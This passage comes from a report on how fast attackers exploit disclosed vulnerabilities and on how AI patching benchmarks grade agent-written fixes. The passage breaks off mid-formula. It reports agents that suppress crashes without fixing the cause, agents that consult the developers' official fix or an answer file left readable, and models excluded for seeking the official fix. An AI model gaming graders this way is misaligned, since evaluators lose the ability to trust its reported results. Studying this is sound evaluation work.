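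Disclosures of new flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so exploitation could have increased even if attackers used the same share of them at the same speed. Google's count includes July and August, the busiest months, while VulnCheck's ends in June, which may be one reason Google found a rise and VulnCheck found steady early exploitation.

The researchers suggested that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program because this is easier than finding a zero-day. Since then, Google has reported an AI system that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). But Rapid7 found AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Investigators may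 miss AI use, since an AI-written exploit can look like any other.

### Attacks within days or hours

Google's example of attackers quickly exploiting a known vulnerability was CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent had found on its own. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more by the seventh day. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things.

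On 5 November 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, the program many administrators use to log in to servers, released a fix for CVE-2026-123158. This vulnerability let an attacker log in to certain accounts on Alpine Linux and similar systems without knowing a password. The security company Previdian recorded an attempt to exploit it less than nine hours after the CVE's publication, and an attacker gained full control of one of the company's honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks (Markovic, 2026, in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*).

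The nine hours show how fast an attack can begin, but not how widespread it was. By the following day, Previdian had counted eight attempts, all from one address and on one sensor, and CISA hadn't added the flaw to its catalogue. Previdian's founder, Ryan Dewhurst, believes that AI is making attackers faster, but he called this flaw "particularly trivial to exploit", which makes this case weak evidence about AI.

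CISA's newer directive, BOD 26-04, recommends patching especially dangerous flaws in as little as three days, according to VulnCheck. BeyondTrust customers who patched three days after disclosure would have been ahead of the first attackers Google saw, but OpenSSH users would have been too late. Organisations usually take weeks or months to patch.

### What attackers learn from a fix

A fix has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions knows where to look for the flaw. The new lines often show what was wrong. If they add a check on message length, the old version probably mishandled long messages. With closed-source software, an attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which takes more skill but can give the same information. The attacker must still find a way to reach the flaw and exploit it. AI has made that work cheaper, as *Aftershock* showed with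 Linux kernel flaws.

Publishing a fix can therefore make an unpatched machine less safe for a time. Suppose a machine has a 0.1% chance of attack each day while few people know about a flaw, and a 1% chance each day once the fix is public. If its owner takes 30 days to install the fix, the chance of an attack in that month is 26%. If nobody had published anything, the chance would have been 3%.

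But installing the fix ends the risk from that flaw, while the risk from a secret flaw keeps accumulating. At 0.1% a day, it would also reach 26% after about 300 days. An owner who installed the fix in three days would face a risk of only 3%, the same as from a month of exposure to the secret flaw. These rates are invented, but they show that owners who patch slowly bear most of the harm from publication, and that secrecy helps them only while the flaw is hard to find.

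### The case for publishing at once

AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret because it makes them easier to find. If a researcher can find a bug with a commercial model, an attacker can too. Garrity counts 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that different people find the same bug often enough to matter. If attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mainly prevents defenders from learning about it.

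Keeping a vulnerability secret also works badly once open-source maintainers have merged the fix in public. An earlier advisory on DCMTK would have shown attackers which change to study, but it would also have let hospitals apply workarounds up to seven weeks sooner.

Some of the people who find flaws are giving vendors less time to fix them before publishing the details. From February 2027, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will give vendors 60 days, and from January 2028 it will give them 30 (Arghire, 2026, in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The aim is to deal with what Shepherd (2026), in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, called an "AI vulnerability avalanche". A shorter deadline pushes vendors to write fixes sooner, but it can't make their customers install them sooner. If a vendor misses the deadline,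 attackers may get the details before any patch exists. Publishing at once is therefore easiest to defend when users have a fix or a workaround they can apply quickly.

Over longer periods, publication seems to make a flaw less useful to attackers. Based on attacks in 2023, security agencies from five English-speaking countries found that attackers had the most success with flaws in the first two years after disclosure, and that the flaws lost value as more owners patched or replaced their systems. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes the finding.

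### Flaws with no known exploitation

All of these delays are for flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. The number of flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that time, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Those figures imply that about 35,000 CVEs were published and that roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, were known to have been exploited within a month of publication.

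The 28.3% figure in Claw Times and Foxxelabs is almost certainly a share of exploited flaws, though both describe it as the share of all CVEs that attackers exploit within 24 hours of disclosure. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September, according to Greig, so their claim would mean that attackers exploited about 19,000 flaws within a day. The Rapid7 figure in the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, is also a share of exploitation, not of all disclosed flaws.

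So far, attackers seem to use AI-discovered flaws about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck examined 1,061 AI-discovered flaws and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as its ratio for all flaws. That share could change as the flaws age, and the flaws can still be severe. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found half of the AI-discovered flaws it studied could let an attacker run code remotely.

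Catalogues of exploited flaws leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, so the true share of flaws that are exploited must be higher than any catalogue shows. For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82 exploited flaws and Flashpoint listed 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. VulnCheck listed 495 for the same period. It saw attackers use 61 of those 495 against deliberately vulnerable machines that it runs, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

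Missed attacks also distort the measured delays. If investigators find only the second attack on a flaw, they record a time-to-exploit that is too long. Studies of recent flaws underestimate the average delay when they end before the slow attacks have happened. These errors don't cancel out predictably, so a change of a few days from one year to the next may be very weak evidence that attackers have become faster or slower.

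Which attacks investigators notice also depends on where they look. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress websites, was the first to report 70 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, and website software made up a third of the list. Hospital imaging systems and substation controllers are monitored by far fewer sensors, so CISA's statement that it knew of no attacks on the DCMTK flaws is weaker evidence of safety than the same statement about a popular WordPress plugin would be.

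## What AI patching benchmarks test

A patching benchmark is a collection of known flaws that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write fixes. Most of these systems are agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person's help. Almost every benchmark ends once the graders have checked the agent's code changes, and some graders check much more than others. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in one benchmark and 59.2% in another.

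### One task from start to finish

SEC-bench tests AI agents on flaws in C and C++ programs. One of these is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The agent gets mruby's source code from before the fix, an input that makes mruby crash, and the commands for building and running the program. It also gets a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't and lists the functions running at the time.

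The agent's edits to the source code make up the diff. The graders build the edited program and run the crashing input again. If mruby no longer crashes, the agent passes. Many other benchmarks add a third check, running the project's existing tests.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passed this task without repairing the flaw. mruby translates a Ruby program into simpler instructions before running it. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into an array. One condition contained the wrong number, so the translator did not pack the arguments of some calls that had 15. The part of mruby that runs the instructions still treated those calls as packed, so it used an ordinary value as the array's address and read the wrong memory.

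mruby's developers corrected the condition in the translator. The agent left it alone and added a check at the point of the crash to make sure that the value was an array. That stopped the crash, but other functions that read their arguments the same way had no such check, so an attacker could still trigger the bad memory read through them. And if the first argument happened to be an array, mruby would use its contents as the full list of arguments and return a wrong result with no error message.

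Agents often patch the code where a program crashes, even when the mistake is elsewhere. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still edited one of the listed functions in 64% of its patches for those tasks, and those patches stopped the crash.

### What each check can miss

A successful build shows only that the code still compiles. An agent could delete the vulnerable feature and pass.

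Rerunning the known trigger shows that one attack has stopped working. Suppose a program saves a file under a name that a server supplies, as DCMTK did, and the known attack uses the name `../../home/anna/.profile`. An agent might add the first line below:

```diff
+ if (name.startsWith("../")) return ERROR;
  save(folder + "/" + name);
```

The new line blocks the known attack but still allows the name `./../../home/anna/.profile`, which leads to the same file because "./" means the current folder.

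Existing tests can show that a patch has broken something only if they cover the behavior it broke. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the web programming language PHP. Its range() function, which lists the values between two limits, crashed if one limit was a number and the other an empty array. The developers corrected the condition that had confused the two types. A more defensive patch could instead reject any call that mixes types. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects range(9.9, '0'), a valid call that PHP programs may rely on.

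The developers had added a test for that call along with their fix. Le and colleagues collected 112 old flaws in 84 projects where the developers had done something similar, and used the new tests as a fourth check. They then ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude on all 112:

| Model | Known trigger no longer works | Older tests pass | Developers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
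| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Nearly every patch passes the older tests, so they barely separate the models. Opus 4.7's patches blocked the trigger in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. Some of the 33 may still have been secure, like the defensive PHP patch. The new tests measure whether a patch does what the developers wanted, which is a stricter standard than removing the flaw.

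Tests can also reject good patches. In the blog post *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, giovannigatti (2026) evaluated five frontier models, including OpenAI's, and found that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes because they differed from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points. Le and colleagues had a similar problem when an agent added its own tests to a file that the developers had also changed. The grading program couldn't combine the two versions and recorded a failure, even though the agent's fix was correct. Such conflicts could affect up to about 32% of cases in one full run, so the researchers now restore the original test files before grading.

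*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) checked 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8% of the patches built successfully, removed the flaw and kept the program working, while 51.4% failed both the security and functional tests.

### Hints and remembered answers

A score also depends on how much help the agent gets. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 instructions for building and testing each project, it blocked the trigger for 92% of C and C++ flaws, up from 72%. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, because most projects in those languages use standard commands.

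When the agent was given the trigger itself for the Go flaws, as readable source code, it blocked 95.2% of the triggers instead of 69.4%. It passed the developers' tests only slightly more often, 48.4% of the time instead of 41.9%. Most of the additional patches that blocked the trigger therefore failed the developers' tests.

Agents sometimes find an existing fix to work from. One agent with web access looked up the flaw, opened the developers' commit and wrote a fix that followed it. Another read an earlier, nearly identical fix in the project's history, as a human programmer might well do. In the third case, the researchers had left the answer in a folder that the agent could read. All three patches would have counted as successes.

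An agent without any of these sources may still reproduce a fix from its training data. Shen and colleagues scored the similarity between AI patches and the developers' patches on SEC-bench, and treated a score above 0.75 (out of 1) as a sign of memorisation. On average, 25% of the agents' patches scored above 0.75, compared with 11% when the same models were given only the vulnerable code and no tools.

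The researchers suggest that an agent remembers more because it sees more of the surrounding code. But an agent that understands the project better should also write patches more like the developers' own, even if it has never seen their fix. A missing length check, for example, may have only one natural repair. The 25% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how often agents reproduced a fix they had seen.

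### The main benchmarks and contests

SEC-bench scores have risen quickly. *SEC-bench* (2025) introduced the benchmark with 200 verified flaws, and the best agent patched 34.0% of them. Shen and colleagues used a version with 300 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of those with at most $5 of model use per task, which leaves little room to measure improvement. A successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), tests whether agents can find flaws in very large programs such as browsers and operating systems, so it doesn't replace the patching test.

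Meta (2025) built AutoPatchBench from crashes in C and C++ programs. The crashes were found by fuzzing, OSS-Fuzz's method of feeding programs unexpected input. After an agent writes a patch, the graders fuzz the program again and compare its behaviour with that of a correctly patched copy. Meta cited earlier work at Google that fixed 15% of such crashes, but that figure is now out of date. Shen and colleagues object that AutoPatchBench compares the internal state of individual functions, which can differ between two programs that do the same thing.

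*PATCHEVAL* (2025) covers 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Python, JavaScript and Go. The model is given the flaw's location in some tasks and has to find it in others. The graders either run the patched program in a sandbox or measure how closely the patch resembles the developers' fix. Resemblance is a weak measure because a good patch may look quite different from that fix. It can also reward memorisation, which Shen and colleagues tried to detect with the same kind of measure.

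*BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies or projects had paid bug bounties, and attaches the payments to the tasks. Codex successfully patched 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422, and Claude Code patched 87.5%. All the agents together solved patching tasks worth $14,793.50, counting each bounty once. These sums measure what somebody would have paid for the fixes, not how much damage the fixes would prevent.

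The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, required much more of its competitors, who got no crash report to start from. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model use. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written, to keep the systems from relying on remembered fixes.

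A patch earned between three and six points, while a trigger, meaning an input that proved a flaw existed, earned one or two. Teams got full points for submitting immediately and half for submitting at the last minute, so the contest rewarded speed, but only in finding flaws and writing patches. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the team had already produced its own trigger for the flaw, which penalised systems that were better at patching flaws than finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's triggers and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

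DARPA announced that the seven systems had together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Researchers still use the contest's material. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026), from the winning team, tests ten agent set-ups on 63 crashes from the final and gives them the triggering inputs and crash logs. This is much easier than the original task because the agents don't have to find the flaws. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) likewise uses only the patching half of the contest's Java tasks, in which a system has to return a diff that stops a crash.

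PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2026, has the most thorough automatic grading of any of these tests. The researchers selected 213 flaws in C and C++ programs whose fixes lay outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They also checked every reference fix by hand, because some official fixes hadn't removed the cause of the flaw.

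To grade a patch, they run it against many variations of the original trigger. One method of fuzzing, which starts from the known attack, produced a median of 33 new triggers per flaw. The patched program must also give the same output as the reference program on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. The researchers tried 11 agents, including these:

| Agent | Original trigger fails | All known triggers fail | Normal behaviour preserved | Solved |
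|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, winner of DARPA's contest | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The two OpenHands rows show why the trigger check is no longer useful for comparing good models. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the trigger-check score by 1.9 percentage points, but raised the share of tasks solved by 15.9 points. Checking only the original trigger overstated success by a factor of 1.83, averaged over all 11 agents.

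Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and allowing up to five times the budget barely helped. The researchers chose flaws that are hard to locate, while many real flaws need only a small change near the crash, so the 59.2% is not the share of ordinary flaws that Codex can fix.

The tests differ most in what they give the agent and in how the graders check its work:

| Test | What the agent starts with | How the graders check the patch |
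|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Code, crash report and trigger | Build it and rerun the trigger |
| AutoPatchBench | Code and a crash found by fuzzing | Rerun the trigger, fuzz again, compare behaviour |
| PatchEval | Code and a known CVE, sometimes with the location | Run it in a sandbox, or compare it with the real fix |
| BountyBench | A system with a flaw that earned a bounty | Retry the known exploit and check that the system still works |
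| AI Cyber Challenge final | Code, with no flaw pointed out | Run all teams' triggers and the project's tests, then review by hand |
| Le and colleagues | Code and a bug report, sometimes with a trigger | Rerun the trigger, then run older tests and the developers' new tests |
| PatchBench | Rewritten code, crash report and trigger | Run many triggers, compare output on harmless inputs, run the project's tests |

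Even careful automatic grading misses some bad patches. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of patches by Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code in which 16% to 38% were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

### 1Password's 6,480 patches

The most disputed results of 2026 come from a study by 1Password, which makes a password manager. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the study, first published on 6 August and updated in October. The researchers chose six serious flaws, in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

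*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tests ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in versions for approved security users, at their default effort settings (medium for ChatGPT, high for Claude). It describes three ways of working: writing the patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of a checking program, and exploring freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that imitated different kinds of developer. The prompts varied in completeness and accuracy, and some gave the wrong cause or proposed the wrong fix.

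With 20 attempts for each combination, this came to 540 patches per flaw for each model, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown of the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
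| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

1Password had expected more than 67% of the patches to be complete fixes. Some patches in the second row, like the defensive patch for PHP, rejected valid input along with malicious input. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a success rate of 47%, apparently because it combined the first two rows.

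Over a third of the patches in those two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often altered suspicious characters in the input, but attackers may find an input that this filter misses. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one. By 1Password's count, only 17% of all the patches were robust.

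Better information helped only a little. With carefully checked guidance, 31% of patches were complete fixes, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. Models succeeded 24.7% of the time with no suggested fix and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong one, according to *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), a Japanese news report on the revised paper. Some models followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tools had found evidence against it.

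The 26% average therefore depends partly on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. The 31% figure is more relevant for a developer who already understands the flaw and doesn't change the tool's settings.

Each attempt, including the automatic checks, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. If each model had produced complete fixes 26% of the time, one complete fix would have cost about $8 to $11. That estimate excludes the work of identifying which of the roughly four patches is complete. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer may need to understand the flaw well enough to have written the fix.

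### Disputes over the 1Password grades

Claude and ChatGPT each graded every patch, starting fresh on the ones they had written themselves. The researchers averaged the two grades and reviewed disagreements by hand. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that repeats figures from the paper.

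The post also describes an error in grading the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail. The graders treated the kernel maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, but it contained a mistake that the maintainers corrected in a later commit. The same mistake appeared in 248 of the AI patches, and the graders caught it in 24. If the other 224 all count as patches that added a flaw, the share of such patches rises from 4.5% of the total to about 8%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that only moved the flaw to another part of the code, so the 26% figure may be too high for the flaws and prompts that 1Password chose.

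Other critics think the study made the models look worse than they are. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The review found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models did not use their highest effort settings. By Trail of Bits' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the agents had been given.

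Wheeler and Trail of Bits both say 86% is too generous a measure of repair. That figure corresponds to the first column of PatchBench's results, where the leading agents score above 97%. 1Password's 26% corresponds more closely to the last column, so a gap between the two figures is to be expected.

Trail of Bits also had an interest in the outcome. It was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software with AI, and Mierczuk and colleagues had criticised two of the project's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the 1Password authors had too. Hussain's own criticisms are that the 1Password paper contains arithmetic errors and neglects earlier research, such as AutoPatchBench.

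1Password now describes the experiment as a first phase. It intended the default settings, cost limits and unreliable information to resemble developers' working conditions, and acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have held the agents back. It proposes studying next whether stronger checking would change the results, but its October update gives no results from a second phase. Anthropic advised the researchers to verify patches by running them instead of only reading them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

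The study is good evidence that developers should review AI patches for complex flaws before applying them. It is much weaker evidence of the best AI can do, because it used default settings and neither of the two models it tested is the latest.

### From a correct patch to a mergeable one

Maintainers can reject a correct patch, for instance because it is hard to read or doesn't fit their plans for the project. The developers' tests that Le and colleagues used capture some of these preferences, but only those someone wrote a test for.

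FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). FrontierCode covers programming in general, so a model could do better or worse on security fixes alone. It also doesn't track what happens to a change in a real project, where a good change may wait for months or arrive after someone else's.

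In the table below, "partly" means the graders check more than the known trigger, for example with additional triggers or manual review, but can still miss a remaining flaw.

| Test | Builds | Blocks the trigger | Fixes the cause | Mergeable | Merged | Released | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| BountyBench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
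| PatchEval | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AutoPatchBench | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Le and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| PatchBench | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| 1Password | Yes | Yes | Partly, as judged by AI models | No | No | No | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | Not a security test | Not a security test | Yes | No | No | No |

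## Whether a correct fix on a benchmark overstates defensive value

None of these benchmarks follows a patch into a released version or onto anyone's computer. The argument that their scores overstate what AI does for defenders has four premises:

1. The score counts correct diffs.
2. A diff protects people only when vulnerable systems change.
3. Writing the diff takes up a small part of the total delay.
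4. When AI speeds up the writing, the later steps don't speed up in proportion.

If all four hold, the score rises more than protection does. An agent that doubles its score from 30% to 60% would then not double the number of protected machines.

In *On finding vulnerabilities and shipping fixes*, Locati (2026) argues from experience that AI security tools have limited or zero value to a company that can't deploy fixes quickly. Every company Locati had worked with scanned its applications, usually monthly or quarterly, and found hundreds or thousands of vulnerabilities each time. Each finding became a ticket, which waited for a prioritisation meeting, an approval board and a maintenance window. "Zero" goes too far, since a fix deployed after three months still ends the exposure.

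### How much time faster writing saves

Suppose a project takes 10 days to triage a report, 4 days to write the fix and 20 days to review and release it, and a typical user takes another 43 days to install it. These invented numbers add up to 77 days.

| Change | Days saved | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes the fix instantly | 4 | 73 | 5% |
| AI triages the report and writes the fix instantly | 14 | 63 | 18% |
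| Users install the fix in half the time | 21.5 | 55.5 | 28% |

A model can save at most 4 days by writing this fix, however good it is. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a job depends on how much of the total time that part takes. Each improvement also leaves less time to save. Once AI has cut the writing from 4 days to 1, even a perfect model can save only 1 of the remaining 74 days.

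The table treats every day as equally dangerous, but attackers often learn about a flaw from its fix. Suppose the project keeps the fix private until release, and a machine has a 0.1% chance of being attacked each day before the release and a 1% chance each day after it. Over the 77 days, its chance of being attacked is 37.3%. Writing the fix instantly lowers that to 37.0%, while halving the installation time lowers it to 22.1%.

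On the other hand, adding up the steps can understate the benefit of faster writing, because much of a project's delay is time spent in a queue. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models defenders who patch flaws one at a time in order of discovery. If γ flaws arrive each week and the defenders can patch μ, a flaw spends an average of 1/(μ − γ) weeks between discovery and patch. With nine arrivals and a capacity of ten, that is one week. If ready-made diffs raise the capacity to eleven, the delay falls to half a week, so 10% more capacity halves it. But if AI also raises arrivals to 10.5, the delay grows to two weeks. Maintainers who triage, write and review with the same few hours could therefore gain or lose far more than 5%. In either case, users still take 43 days to install the fix.

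### Wrong grades are a separate fault

A benchmark can also overstate defensive value by passing patches that don't work. Codex passed 97% of SEC-bench's tasks, but Shen and colleagues warn that a passing patch may only suppress the crash. If a project released a patch like that, every user could install it the same day and still be open to attack.

A patch that blocks the known attack but breaks part of a feature is sometimes better than nothing, because it can stop attackers who only copy a published exploit, much as a workaround does. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That is true if everybody stops looking.

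Better graders can correct this fault, as PatchBench's extra triggers partly do, but not the one in the four premises. If a perfect grader lowered an agent's score from 97% to 60%, the score would still measure correct diffs rather than protected machines.

### What a benchmark claims to measure

A hospital's delay in installing a fix doesn't invalidate a test of whether an agent can repair code. The mistake may lie with readers who take the score as a forecast of safety, rather than with the benchmark.

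*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can make a vulnerable codebase safe to use. Each of its 250 tasks is a real open-source project with newly planted flaws. The agent is told what the system does and what threats it faces, but not what the flaws are, where they are or how many there are. A patch passes if it blocks the exploits and the program's normal functions still work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of the time on a single attempt and passing 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. These results are a fair measure of how well an agent can secure a codebase.

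The paper also describes the benchmark as a measure of whether agents' "defensive capabilities keep pace" with their offensive ones. This is a claim about agents, but readers could easily take it as one about defenders. A government would be making the mistake that the four premises describe if it compared an offensive score with a defensive one and worried less because the two were rising together. The first premise is therefore true of the benchmarks, but it is an objection to them only when somebody uses the score to estimate protection.

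### When writing is the bottleneck

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue for the third premise. They distinguish leading-edge organisations, such as Google, from "trailing-edge" ones that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They say AI may help vendors write fixes sooner, but that the speed of writing fixes isn't what keeps most systems insecure. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

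A model that wrote fixes instantly would not have helped the victims of two attacks in 2017, because the fixes already existed. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, patched a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts within days of its announcement in March but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans.

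Murphy and Stone have weaker evidence about how long vendors take to write fixes. They cite a statement by Google's Project Zero that vendors had met its deadline for fixing 96.9% of the issues it reported. The deadline was normally 90 days, so a vendor that needed 85 days would count as a success. Upstream delays have become more serious since 2025. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the bugs Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic blamed limited human capacity to triage and report bugs and to design and deploy patches. It gave no separate figures for these tasks, so writing fixes could account for more of the delay than the invented example assumes.

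The share also depends on who runs the software. In a hosted service, such as webmail, one company writes the code and runs it, and its customers install nothing. Automatic updates also shorten the last step. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, writing always takes 4 days:

| Situation | Triage | Writing | Review and release | Installation | Saved by instant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
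| Users install the fix themselves | 10 | 4 | 20 | 43 | 5% |
| Automatic updates | 10 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 11% |
| A company's own hosted service | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 40% |

This is one reason the Firefox and Claude Security results look so much better than those for open-source projects in general. Murphy and Stone also note that cloud services get fixes faster than software that customers run themselves. Moving to one may do more for a trailing-edge company than any improvement in AI patching.

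If a project is abandoned, nobody may ever write the fix. An AI-written diff then makes protection possible, a benefit that counting the days saved would miss. But somebody still has to build and install the repaired program. A company that compiles its own copy can do this, while the owner of a device usually can't change its firmware. After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, some devices never got a fix because their makers had gone out of business.

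A flaw that developers remove before release needs no patch, so the second premise doesn't apply. Google used AI to find a bug in the SQLite database engine and had it fixed before the faulty code reached users. For work like this, the ability to find and repair flaws is nearly all that matters, so a benchmark such as CWE-bench comes much closer to measuring defensive value. This work is also getting cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of the time at an average cost of 4 cents per attempt, so a developer could run it on every change.

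For now, most of the code organisations run has already been released. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to favour defenders in the long run by reducing bugs per line, but they take no position on whether the total number of bugs will fall, since AI also helps people write more code.

### Whether the later steps speed up too

The fourth premise is the one most likely to become false. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, list other defensive jobs for AI, including sorting bug reports, removing duplicates, reviewing proposed changes and moving companies off old systems. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI could keep an inventory of a company's software by reading its logs and network traffic, which might have found the server that Equifax forgot. Staff could also use the inventory to see which alerts they can ignore because the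 vulnerable feature is switched off.

But these tools are harder to introduce than a patch-writing agent. Programming languages are much the same everywhere, while each company has its own mix of machines, networks and old software, so an inventory tool has to be adapted to each company. An agent that writes excellent C patches may not help much with that work.

There are some signs of faster releases. Anthropic wrote in May that vendors were releasing patched software much faster, citing a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches and faster fixing at Oracle. In September, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). These examples don't show whether customers install patches sooner, and a larger release may take them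 longer to test. Meanwhile, GitHub's reviews of advisories became much slower during 2026.

Cosandal and colleagues show why speeding up only some of the steps may not be enough. In one version of their model, each attacker who exploits a flaw attracts others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially until defenders patch it. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if

min(δ, μ − γ) > κ

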